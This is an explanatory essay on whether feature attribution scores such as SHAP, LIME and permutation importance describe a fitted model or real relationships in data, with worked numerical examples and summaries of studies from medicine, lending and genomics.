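# Do feature importances reflect real relationships or the choice of model?

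## Feature attributions, model classes and two meanings of faithfulness

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input moved a predictive model's output for a particular case. The models learn from tables of past cases, where each row is a patient, a borrower or a tissue sample and each column is a feature, such as age, income or the activity of a gene. Many of these models combine features in ways that nobody can work out from the fitted formula, so researchers have developed attribution methods to show which features a prediction depended on. Readers often treat a high score as a finding about the patients or borrowers themselves. It is uncertain whether this is justified, because the same feature can have very different scores in two models that predict about equally well.

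Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, describe such a case from intensive care. They trained four models on American hospital records to predict which patients would die in hospital. Two of the models, a logistic regression and a tree-based model called AdaBoost, correctly predicted that a young patient with a temperature of 40.6 °C would survive. The fever was the second strongest factor in favour of survival in the logistic regression, but not in AdaBoost. A doctor would want to know whether high fever really goes with survival among such patients, or whether its high ranking comes from the kind of model used.

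*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) distinguishes several terms that people often mix up. A model is a fixed function from feature values to a prediction. A model class is a set of such functions that the analyst chooses in advance, such as all linear ones. An algorithm takes a dataset and returns one model from the class. An attribution describes one prediction by one model, whereas a feature importance describes a whole model or dataset and is often the average size of the attributions over many cases.

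### What each model class can represent

The common model classes differ in how they handle curves and interactions. Risk follows a curve when, for example, both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

A linear model has the form $f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$. Each feature has one slope, which stays the same across its whole range and for every value of the other features. Logistic regression, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, converts the same kind of sum into a probability with an S-shaped function. Neither model can represent an interaction unless the analyst adds a product of two features. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in which the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses comes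 up heads. The two tosses together determine the outcome, but neither carries any information about it alone. A logistic regression fitted to such data has slopes near zero and predicts no better than chance.

A decision tree can get all of those cases right. It splits the cases on one feature, splits each half again on another, and predicts a constant for each final group. Tree ensembles combine many such trees. A random forest trains them in parallel on different subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Boosting methods such as AdaBoost and XGBoost train them in sequence, so that each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Nested splits capture interactions, and many small steps can follow a curve. Trees are weaker on linear relationships, because they can only approximate a straight line in steps. Levy, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches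 for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries*, suspect that tree ensembles failed to beat logistic regression on their data for this reason, because the experts who chose the predictors may have favoured those linearly related to risk.

Neural networks pass weighted sums of the features through simple non-linear functions, layer after layer. With enough units, they can approximate any continuous curve or interaction, and their fitted surface is usually smoother than a tree ensemble's. However, a network trained on a limited table of data may not learn the true relationship, even if it could represent it.

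These constraints also shape the attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives the example of an outcome that depends on the product of education and experience. A boosted tree model can learn the product and concentrate its attributions on those two features. A logistic regression has no product term, so it spreads weight over education, experience and any features correlated with them. The two models may predict new cases equally well.

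The same explanation is unlikely to fully account for the feverish patient's result. A logistic regression has only one slope for temperature, so if patients with low temperatures die more often, it has to treat those with high temperatures as safer. But the random forest in the same study, which can fit nonlinear relationships, also ranked the fever second among the factors favoring survival.

### Four ways to compute a score

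Standardised regression coefficients require a linear model. A slope per year of age can't be compared directly with a slope per degree of temperature, because the units differ. The analyst therefore multiplies each slope by the standard deviation of its feature, which gives the change in the model's output when that feature increases by one standard deviation. Some analysts also divide by the standard deviation of the outcome.

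Permutation importance works for any model class. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used Python library, sets out the steps. Measure how well the fitted model scores on a dataset, and call the result $s$. Shuffle the column of feature $j$ among the cases, so that each case gets somebody else's value, and measure the score again. Repeat this $K$ times and take the average loss:

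$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j}$$

In the manual's example, a linear model predicts the progress of diabetes with an $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variance that the model accounts for) of 0.356. Across 30 shuffles of each feature, $R^2$ fell by an average of 0.204 for a blood measurement labelled s5 and 0.176 for body mass index. The manual warns that these drops measure a feature's importance to one particular model, which may differ from its predictive value in general. When two features are strongly correlated, the model can still use one while the other is shuffled, so both may look unimportant. Fisher and colleagues use a ratio instead of a difference. A ratio of 2 means that the model's error doubles when the feature becomes uninformative, and a ratio of 1 means that the error doesn't change.

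LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) explains one prediction at a time by fitting a small linear model around it. The method generates many altered versions of the case, runs the original model on each, weights each version by its closeness to the real case, and fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The coefficients hold only near the case, within a range that depends on the weighting function $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the case and $\sigma$ is a width the user chooses.

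SHAP also starts from one prediction, but borrows its rule from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the winnings. Begin with no knowledge of the case, when the best available output is the model's average prediction. Reveal the features one by one and note how far each moves the expected output. A feature's contribution may depend on what came before it, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. In symbols, for feature $i$ among a set $N$ of $d$ features:

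$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here $S$ runs over all groups of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are available. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the group. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features.

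The model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ has two independent features, both with mean 1. Its average prediction is 3, and its prediction for a case with the values (3, 1) is 7, so the attributions must divide a difference of 4 between the features. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the prediction from 3 to 7, and $x_2$ then adds nothing because its value is average. Revealing $x_2$ first leaves the prediction at 3, and $x_1$ then adds 4. Both orders therefore give attributions of 4 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. For any linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its slope times its distance from the mean, which here gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 and 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The model still uses $x_2$ even though its attribution is 0 in this case; if $x_2$ were 5, its attribution would be 4.

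The four methods return different numbers even on this tiny model. Suppose both features have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's errors are unrelated to them.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised coefficient | 2 | 1 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 8 | 2 |
| LIME at (3, 1), with no penalty and features in their own units | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP at (3, 1) | 4 | 0 |

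None of these is a mistake. Importance based on squared error depends on the squared slopes, SHAP multiplies each slope by the feature's distance from its mean, and LIME reports the local slope. Over many cases, the average size of a linear model's SHAP values tracks the standardised coefficients, because it grows with both the slope and the feature's spread. Levy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.914 between the two in their logistic regression.

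Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP from three conditions. The attributions and the baseline must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must receive zero, and a feature's attribution must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Among methods that express a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only the Shapley value meets these conditions. However, the proof takes the value function $v$ as given, so it leaves open how to define the model's output when a feature is missing. The two usual choices, the interventional and the conditional value function, differ when features are correlated.

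Attributions also depend on the reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the model $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference case, each feature receives one half. With (1, 0), $x_1$ receives 0 and $x_2$ receives 1, although neither the model nor the prediction has changed. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

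### Faithful to the model and faithful to the data

An attribution is faithful to the model if it correctly describes how the fitted model uses a feature, and faithful to the data if it correctly describes how the feature is related to the outcome in the population. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right aim depends on how the attribution will be used. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model needs an attribution that is faithful to the model, since only the features in that model can change the decision. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response needs one that is faithful to the data, since the particular model is just one of many that might fit the same measurements.

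An attribution can be faithful to the model and still mislead about the data. Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which $x_1$ has no relation to the outcome, $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and the model predicts $x_1 - x_2$. The prediction is always zero, and the mean squared error is 1. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to 3 because the two features no longer cancel. The permutation importance of $x_1$ is therefore 2, which correctly describes the model but wrongly suggests that $x_1$ is related to the outcome. An attribution can also miss a real relationship, as when a model uses one of two nearly identical genes and gives the other no weight. A score of zero for the unused gene is faithful to the model, but it would lead the biologist to drop a gene that carries almost the same information as the one the model uses.

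"The data" can also mean either the sample or the population it came from. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that some of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host". This described the model fairly, and the link was present in the sample, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts and 99% of those were in the atheism group. But the link had nothing to do with either subject and would not hold in posts from elsewhere. Faithfulness to the data therefore has to mean faithfulness to the population the reader cares about, which the sample may represent badly. Even then, the attribution describes a statistical relationship, and neither kind of faithfulness establishes the causal claim that changing a feature would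 change the outcome.

### What can change a score

A feature's score can change with the attribution method, the model class, the data sample or the random seed. To show that the model class caused a disagreement between scores, researchers have to hold the other three fixed.

The attribution method alone can change how features are ranked, as the table above shows. Ewald and colleagues give an example using 731 days of bicycle rentals. They trained one random forest and ranked its 12 features by permutation importance, then by a method that retrains the model without each feature in turn. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records ranked in the top six both times, but in a different order.

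Model class matters because it limits the curves and interactions a model can represent. Thackshanaramana points out that a linear model's SHAP value for one feature, under the slope-times-distance rule, can never depend on the value of another, while a tree model's can. Training on more data does not remove this difference.

A different sample of cases gives a different fitted model, and often different averages from which scores are measured. Analysts usually estimate this variation by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from their data with replacement and recomputing the score each time.

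The random seed determines the outcome of random steps such as setting a neural network's starting weights and shuffling values in permutation importance. In the diabetes example from scikit-learn, the standard deviation across shuffles was about 0.05 for each of the two leading features, and their average scores differed by only 0.028, so a single shuffle could easily reverse their order. LIME's explanations also vary with its random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this noise because distant samples get little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in the procedure that users should not overlook.

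To measure how far two sets of scores agree, most studies use a rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks the features by each set of scores, takes the difference $d_j$ between the two ranks of each feature $j$, and computes, for $n$ features without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose two models rank five features, and the second model's list swaps first place with third and fourth with fifth. The squared differences in rank add up to 10, and $\rho$ is 0.5. Thackshanaramana counts any value below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, and prefers ranks to raw scores because auditors and regulators tend to work with statements such as "prior convictions is the top factor". But ranks don't show whether two features were nearly tied or far apart, and swapping two neighbours at the bottom of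 the list lowers $\rho$ as much as swapping the top two. Levy and colleagues therefore added a second measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

Researchers hold four different views of what an importance score can be faithful to. Some hold that an attribution describes only the fitted model, so two models with different scores simply work differently. Others treat importance as a property of the population that exists independently of any model, and that a model only helps to estimate. A third group assigns importance to the whole set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one, and reports the range of a feature's scores across that set. A fourth group would start with simple models and simple statistics, and would trust a complex model's scores only where it has shown some advantage over them.

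## The view that an attribution describes only the fitted model

If an attribution describes only the fitted model, the logistic regression and AdaBoost can give different scores for the feverish patient and both sets can be correct, because the two models treat temperature differently. On this view, neither set supports a conclusion about fever.

The best argument for this view comes from models that have learned something false. Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier treated the word "Posting" as a sign of atheism, and LIME was useful because it exposed this error. A score adjusted to reflect how the word actually relates to atheism would have hidden it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the similar example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model predicts disease from a watermark on the X-ray. The view is also practical,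 because an analyst can check a claim about a fitted model directly by running it on any input as often as she likes, whereas she sees the population only through a sample.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value, using both the interventional and the conditional version. They then set up to ten features to their averages, one after another in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. (Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of default, and are the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its terms.) Following the interventional rankings lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ones.

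That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean subtracts exactly its interventional SHAP value from the output. The test confirms that interventional SHAP describes the model. It doesn't show that applicants could use the advice, since one of the features was age, which they can't change.

### Two rules for a missing feature

Most models can't run with a blank input, so the value function $v(S)$ has to supply an output when features are missing. The interventional rule keeps the known features at the values of the case and fills in the rest from other cases, whether or not the combination is plausible. The conditional rule averages only over cases that share the known values. With $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown features,

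$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model does not use. Both features have mean 0, and the case to explain is (1, 1).

| Known features | Output, interventional rule | Output, conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
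| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional rule, learning $x_2$ never changes the output, so $x_1$ receives 1 and $x_2$ receives 0. Under the conditional rule, learning either feature reveals the other, so whichever comes first receives the full 1. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each averages one half. A weaker correlation gives $x_2$ a smaller share. If the two features were normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the conditional values would be 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

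Supporters of the interventional rule appeal to a condition called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output. Chen and colleagues show that the conditional rule violates this condition on real data. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 participants in an American health survey from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left body mass index out of the model. The interventional rule gave body mass index a score of zero, but the conditional rule gave it some of the other features' credit because it is correlated with them.

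Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, argue that whether the interventional rule is the right choice for describing a model depends on who is asking. They apply the function $f = x_1$ in two settings where $x_2$ is associated with $x_1$. In a court, $x_1$ is a record of reoffending and $x_2$ is race, and a convict is entitled to see that race has no direct effect on the risk score. In a hospital, $x_1$ is a high heart rate and $x_2$ is obesity, and they want obesity to receive some credit because losing weight could lower the heart rate. This reason assumes that obesity raises the heart rate, which the conditional rule can't establish, since it would give obesity the same credit if a third factor caused both conditions.

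Michiels and colleagues propose splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part that arises through dependent features. In the copied-feature example, the half that $x_1$ receives is entirely direct, and the half that $x_2$ receives comes entirely from dependence. A reader who sees both parts can answer the convict's and the patient's questions from one calculation, although the direct parts no longer add up to the prediction. Michiels and colleagues also object to Chen and colleagues' labels. They argue that conditional values are true to the model as well as to the data, because the data affect the score only through what the fitted model computes.

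A model can discriminate by race even if race has a score of zero. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino recalled the Apple Card dispute of 2019. Gender was not an input to the model, yet women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles. The interventional rule would, by definition, give gender a score of zero. An auditor looking for a stand-in for gender among the other features needs the conditional rule or, as Chen and colleagues point out, an ordinary correlation analysis.

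*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) concludes that both rules have serious defects. Under the conditional rule, scores depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, $f = AB$, each with mean 0, and the case is (1, 1). Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1, so $A$ and $B$ receive one half each. Now add $C$, an exact copy of $B$. The feature that raises the expected output to 1 still gets the full credit for that order. That feature is $A$ in two thirds of the orders, and $B$ and $C$ in one sixth each. Together, $B$ and $C$ therefore receive one third, down from the one half that $B$ received alone. If $B$ were a protected characteristic, an auditor could make it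 look less influential by listing a duplicate.

The interventional rule has the opposite problem, because it runs the model on cases that can't occur. Suppose again that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $g = 6x_1 - 5x_2$. They make identical predictions for every real case, yet at (1, 1) the interventional scores are 1 and 0 for $f$, and 6 and −5 for $g$. The scores correctly describe each formula, but the formulas differ only on inputs that no real person has. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this gap by building models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that the explanation method generates, so that the explanations look fair.

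For many published SHAP values, readers can't tell which rule was used to compute them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. But KernelSHAP, their algorithm for any kind of model, fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, which approximates the interventional rule. TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for tree ensembles, has versions for both rules.

The second experiment by Chen and colleagues tested attributions as a guide to biology rather than to the model. Using measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, they picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and set the rest to zero. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 at each position in the list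 than ranking by interventional values, because the conditional method also gives credit to correlated genes that the Lasso dropped.

They found that Elastic Net, a linear regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, also recovered more of the 40 than the Lasso did when they scored both with the interventional rule. Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Since the data and the attribution rule were the same, the better list came from the choice of model. This agrees with the model-only view, because the interventional scores correctly showed that the two models had used different genes. A biologist who read either list as a list of causes would have been relying on a property of the fitting procedure.

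### Disagreement about one fixed model

If attributions describe the model, different methods applied to the same prediction by the same model might be expected to agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues examined how often they do, first by interviewing 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

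All but one of the practitioners interviewed said that raw scores from different methods aren't comparable, so they don't count a difference in scores as disagreement. They compare the top five or ten features and see disagreement when the lists contain different features (21 of 25), when the signs differ (19) or when the order differs (18). One had seen a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

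Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, so two lists that share three of their top five score 0.6. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. They applied the measures to six attribution methods, using four datasets and eight models that ranged from logistic regression to image networks. The methods often disagreed, across model classes and types of data. In their summary of the study, Sarpong and Commey put the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues also surveyed 24 data scientists about how they settle such disagreements. In 86% of the responses, the data scientist either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know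 what to do.

Sarpong and Commey reply, in their taxonomy of July 2026, that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods compute different quantities. They trace the differences to five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference case against which a method compares the prediction;
- the path along which some methods add up the model's slopes between the reference and the case;
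- the distribution of altered cases that a method such as LIME samples;
- the rule by which some methods pass a score backwards through a neural network's layers.

The reply is right about many disagreements, such as the one over $x_2$ in the model $2x_1 + x_2$, where LIME gives a slope and SHAP gives a difference from the average. The two methods can both be correct even when their signs are opposite, because a feature's current value may raise the output above the average while a further increase in the feature would lower it.

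But the reply also weakens the promise, because a statement such as "income was the most important feature for this prediction" is incomplete until somebody names the quantity being measured. Sarpong and Commey accept this and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices. The data scientists in the survey mostly chose between methods without understanding that they measure different quantities, and they could not have learned this from the software's output.

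### What a score implies about the model's behaviour

Even a correct value of a well-defined score may not show how the output would change if a feature changed, which is what auditors and loan applicants usually want to know. For example, the model $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ has one feature, and its output is 0 at the reference case $x = 0$. At $x = 3$ the output is 3, so the feature receives +3 if the attributions must add up to the difference from the reference. Yet raising $x$ from 3 to 4 lowers the output to 0. At $x = 4$ the attribution is 0, although the output there falls at a rate of 4 per unit increase in $x$.

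Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average output over a set of reference cases. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained.

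The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around the case, and some of the reference cases must lie outside the range in which the user wants to know the model's behaviour. Second, the model class must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with many different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Reasonably sized neural networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and their scores do reveal the slopes.

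Suppose a user judges from an attribution whether the model's output rises with income near this applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only the attribution can do better than guessing, as measured by the sum of specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the lowest probability of correctly answering "no" across all models in the class where the output doesn't rise, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly answering "yes" across all those where it does. A coin toss scores 0.5 on each, for a total of 1. No rule can beat that total because a complete method depends on the model's output at the distant reference cases. Someone could keep the model's behaviour near the applicant the same, change it elsewhere, and obtain almost any attribution.

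The theorem shows that scores meeting two attractive conditions can't support certain inferences. This is a narrower result than the one Sarpong and Commey describe, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable conditions at once. It is also a worst-case result over all models in a class, so it leaves open whether the scores work for the models that training on real data usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a calculation over random polynomial models and experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. In both settings, complete and linear methods could fail on average too. They also cite a study of clinical trials that made such an inference, taking a Shapley value near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

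Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, reach a harsher verdict with classifiers small enough to check by hand. One has two yes-or-no features and these outputs:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The case to explain is (1, 1), with output 3. The output is 3 exactly when $x_1$ is 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Here $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. They prove that an irrelevant feature never appears in a smallest set of changes that would alter the prediction.

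The SHAP values give the opposite result. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 2.5. Knowing $x_1 = 1$ moves it to 3, and knowing $x_2 = 1$ moves it to 3.5. The feature $x_1$ adds 0.5 when it comes first and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second, so its SHAP value, the average of the two, is 0. The irrelevant $x_2$ adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.5.

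How damaging this is depends on what the outputs mean. If 0, 3 and 4 are only names for classes, averaging them is meaningless, and the analyst should instead explain an output that equals 1 when the class is 3 and 0 otherwise. SHAP then gives $x_1$ a score of one half and $x_2$ a score of zero, which matches their relevance. If the outputs are real quantities, such as numbers of hospital visits, SHAP has correctly divided the difference between 3 and the average of 2.5. But recoding doesn't remove every counterexample. Huang and Marques-Silva report that they had earlier found classifiers with yes-or-no outputs in which irrelevant features outranked relevant ones.

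These examples show that a SHAP score of zero doesn't always mean "this feature made no difference here", even for a table with four rows. They don't prove that SHAP miscalculates anything, because relevance is only one of the quantities a score could measure.

### Output scale and approximation

A model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes can output a probability, log-odds or a decision. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, show that this choice can change both the sign of a feature's score and which feature ranks first, even though all three outputs always put cases in a consistent order.

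Their formulas are easiest to follow in a probit model, which is similar to logistic regression but uses the normal curve to convert a linear score into a probability. Let the linear score be $1 + x_1 + x_2$, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. When both features are 0, their SHAP values are both 0 for the linear score but about 0.14 and 0.05 for the probability. Learning that a feature is average doesn't change the expected score, but it reduces uncertainty about the score, which raises the expected probability because the probability curve flattens towards 1. If $x_1$ falls slightly, to −0.1, its SHAP value is −0.1 for the linear score and about +0.11 for the probability.

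When SHAP explains a model's decisions, the values also jump at the threshold, so nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. None of this is an error, but it can distort comparisons between model classes. Explaining one model in log-odds and another in probabilities will produce differences unrelated to what the models learned.

Differences also come from the calculation. The number of feature groups in the Shapley formula doubles with each new feature, so most software estimates the values from a sample of groups. In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) tested how much this matters in drug research. They trained models to recognise molecules active against each of ten proteins. Each molecule was described by 2,048 yes-or-no features that record small groups of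 neighbouring atoms. The models were a random forest, a neural network and two support vector machines, which classify a molecule by its similarity to training examples. All were highly accurate. They then explained each model twice, once with KernelSHAP and once with a method designed for that type of model.

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97 for the random forest but agreed poorly for the other three models. Fewer than 20% of the features accounted for 90% of the total score with KernelSHAP, compared with around 60% with the exact methods for the two support vector machines. KernelSHAP's scores for one support vector machine had a correlation of 0.94 with its scores for the other, and of about 0.75 with its scores for the neural network. Changing the calculation for a fixed model could therefore alter the scores more than changing the model did.

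Approximation doesn't explain the whole gap. The exact values for the support vector machines were on a logarithmic scale, which could change the scores even if KernelSHAP had made no sampling error. The methods still identified informative features, though they gave different estimates of how much each one contributed. When Lamens and Bajorath removed the lowest-ranked features and retrained the models, accuracy held up until few features were left, whichever method had supplied the ranking.

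### Correlated features and direct questions

Cickovic and Serafino blame much of the trouble on the assumption that features are independent. They generated datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a boosted tree model and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Over 500 repetitions with independent features, the rankings nearly matched the true weights. When the features were correlated, with a median absolute correlation of only about 0.2, the typical rank correlation with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs produced negative values.

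The paper presents this as a failure to reveal what drives a model's behaviour, but it compared the explanations with the process that generated the data. A random forest may rely on a correlated stand-in for a true cause, and the test would count a score that accurately reported this as a mistake. The experiment gives strong reason not to read attributions as facts about the world, but it is weaker evidence against the view that they describe the model, because it doesn't separate errors in the fitted models from errors in the explanations.

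One response to correlation is to score groups of related features together. Cickovic and Serafino suggest groups such as socioeconomic status and credit behaviour, but admit that groups are hard to define when many variables are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can't represent certain very simple functions that have just one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can.

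Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it many times on altered inputs. For $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ at $x = 3$, two extra runs are enough: the output is 3.19 at 2.9 and 2.79 at 3.1, so it falls as $x$ rises. This method answers questions about the formula, such as whether a lender's model reacts to a feature it should ignore. It doesn't remove the difficulty with dependent features, because the fitted model doesn't contain information about which features move together in the population. In $g = 6x_1 - 5x_2$, where $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, raising $x_1$ alone by one unit raises the output by 6, but in every real case $x_2$ rises too and the output goes up by 1.

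## The view that importance is a property of the population

Statisticians who want to learn about the population often define importance without a fitted model. They start from the best possible predictor, the function an analyst would use if she knew the population exactly. A feature's importance is the predictive power she would lose if she couldn't use that feature.

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, make this precise. Let $V(f, P_0)$ measure how well a function $f$ predicts the outcome in the population $P_0$. Let $f_0$ be the best function of all the features and $f_{0,-j}$ the best function that ignores feature $j$. The importance of feature $j$ is

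$$\psi_j = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,-j}, P_0).$$

Neither the accuracy of the best predictor nor that of the best predictor that ignores a feature depends on a model class, so the difference between them doesn't either. In the example where the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two coins comes up heads, the best predictor is always right, and the best predictor that ignores one coin is right half the time. Each coin therefore has an importance of 0.5. A logistic regression would score both coins near zero, which on this view is a bad estimate of their importance.

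The number still depends on the measure $V$ and the list of features. $V$ can be $R^2$, accuracy or the AUC, which is the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In a simulated population with two independent features, Williamson and colleagues calculated importances of 0.136 and 0.236 for accuracy but 0.105 and 0.221 for the AUC. A feature also loses importance when the analyst adds others that carry the same information.

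### From the definition to an estimate

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, proposed a simple way to measure such a loss, which they called leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature). The analyst trains a model, trains it again without the feature, and compares the two models' errors on new cases. As Ewald and colleagues point out, the original confidence intervals describe only the models trained on that one sample. The procedure of Williamson and colleagues aims at the best possible predictors instead:

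1. Divide the cases at random into several groups, such as five.
2. Set one group aside. On the remaining cases, train one model with all the features and another without feature $j$.
3. Measure how well each model predicts the group set aside, and subtract the second result from the first.
4. Repeat this for every group and average the differences.
5. Estimate the standard error, and go 1.96 standard errors either side of the average to get a 95% confidence interval.

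Suppose there are 1,000 cases and $V$ is accuracy. In 60 cases only the full model is right, and in 20 cases only the reduced model is right. The estimated importance is 0.04, the standard error is about 0.009, and the interval runs from 0.023 to 0.057.

Different learners can reach the same answer because $f_0$ maximizes $V$, and near a maximum, a small error in the function lowers $V$ by only about the square of that error. With $R^2$, the reduction is the average squared distance between the fitted function and $f_0$, divided by the variance of the outcome. Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, so the learner's error has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 cases, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1, and its square, 0.01, equals $n^{-1/2}$. If two learners' errors shrink this fast both with and without the feature, their estimates will differ by much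 less than the sampling noise. The error of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship does not, because it stops shrinking however many cases the analyst collects. When $V$ is accuracy, there must also be few cases whose true probability is close to one half.

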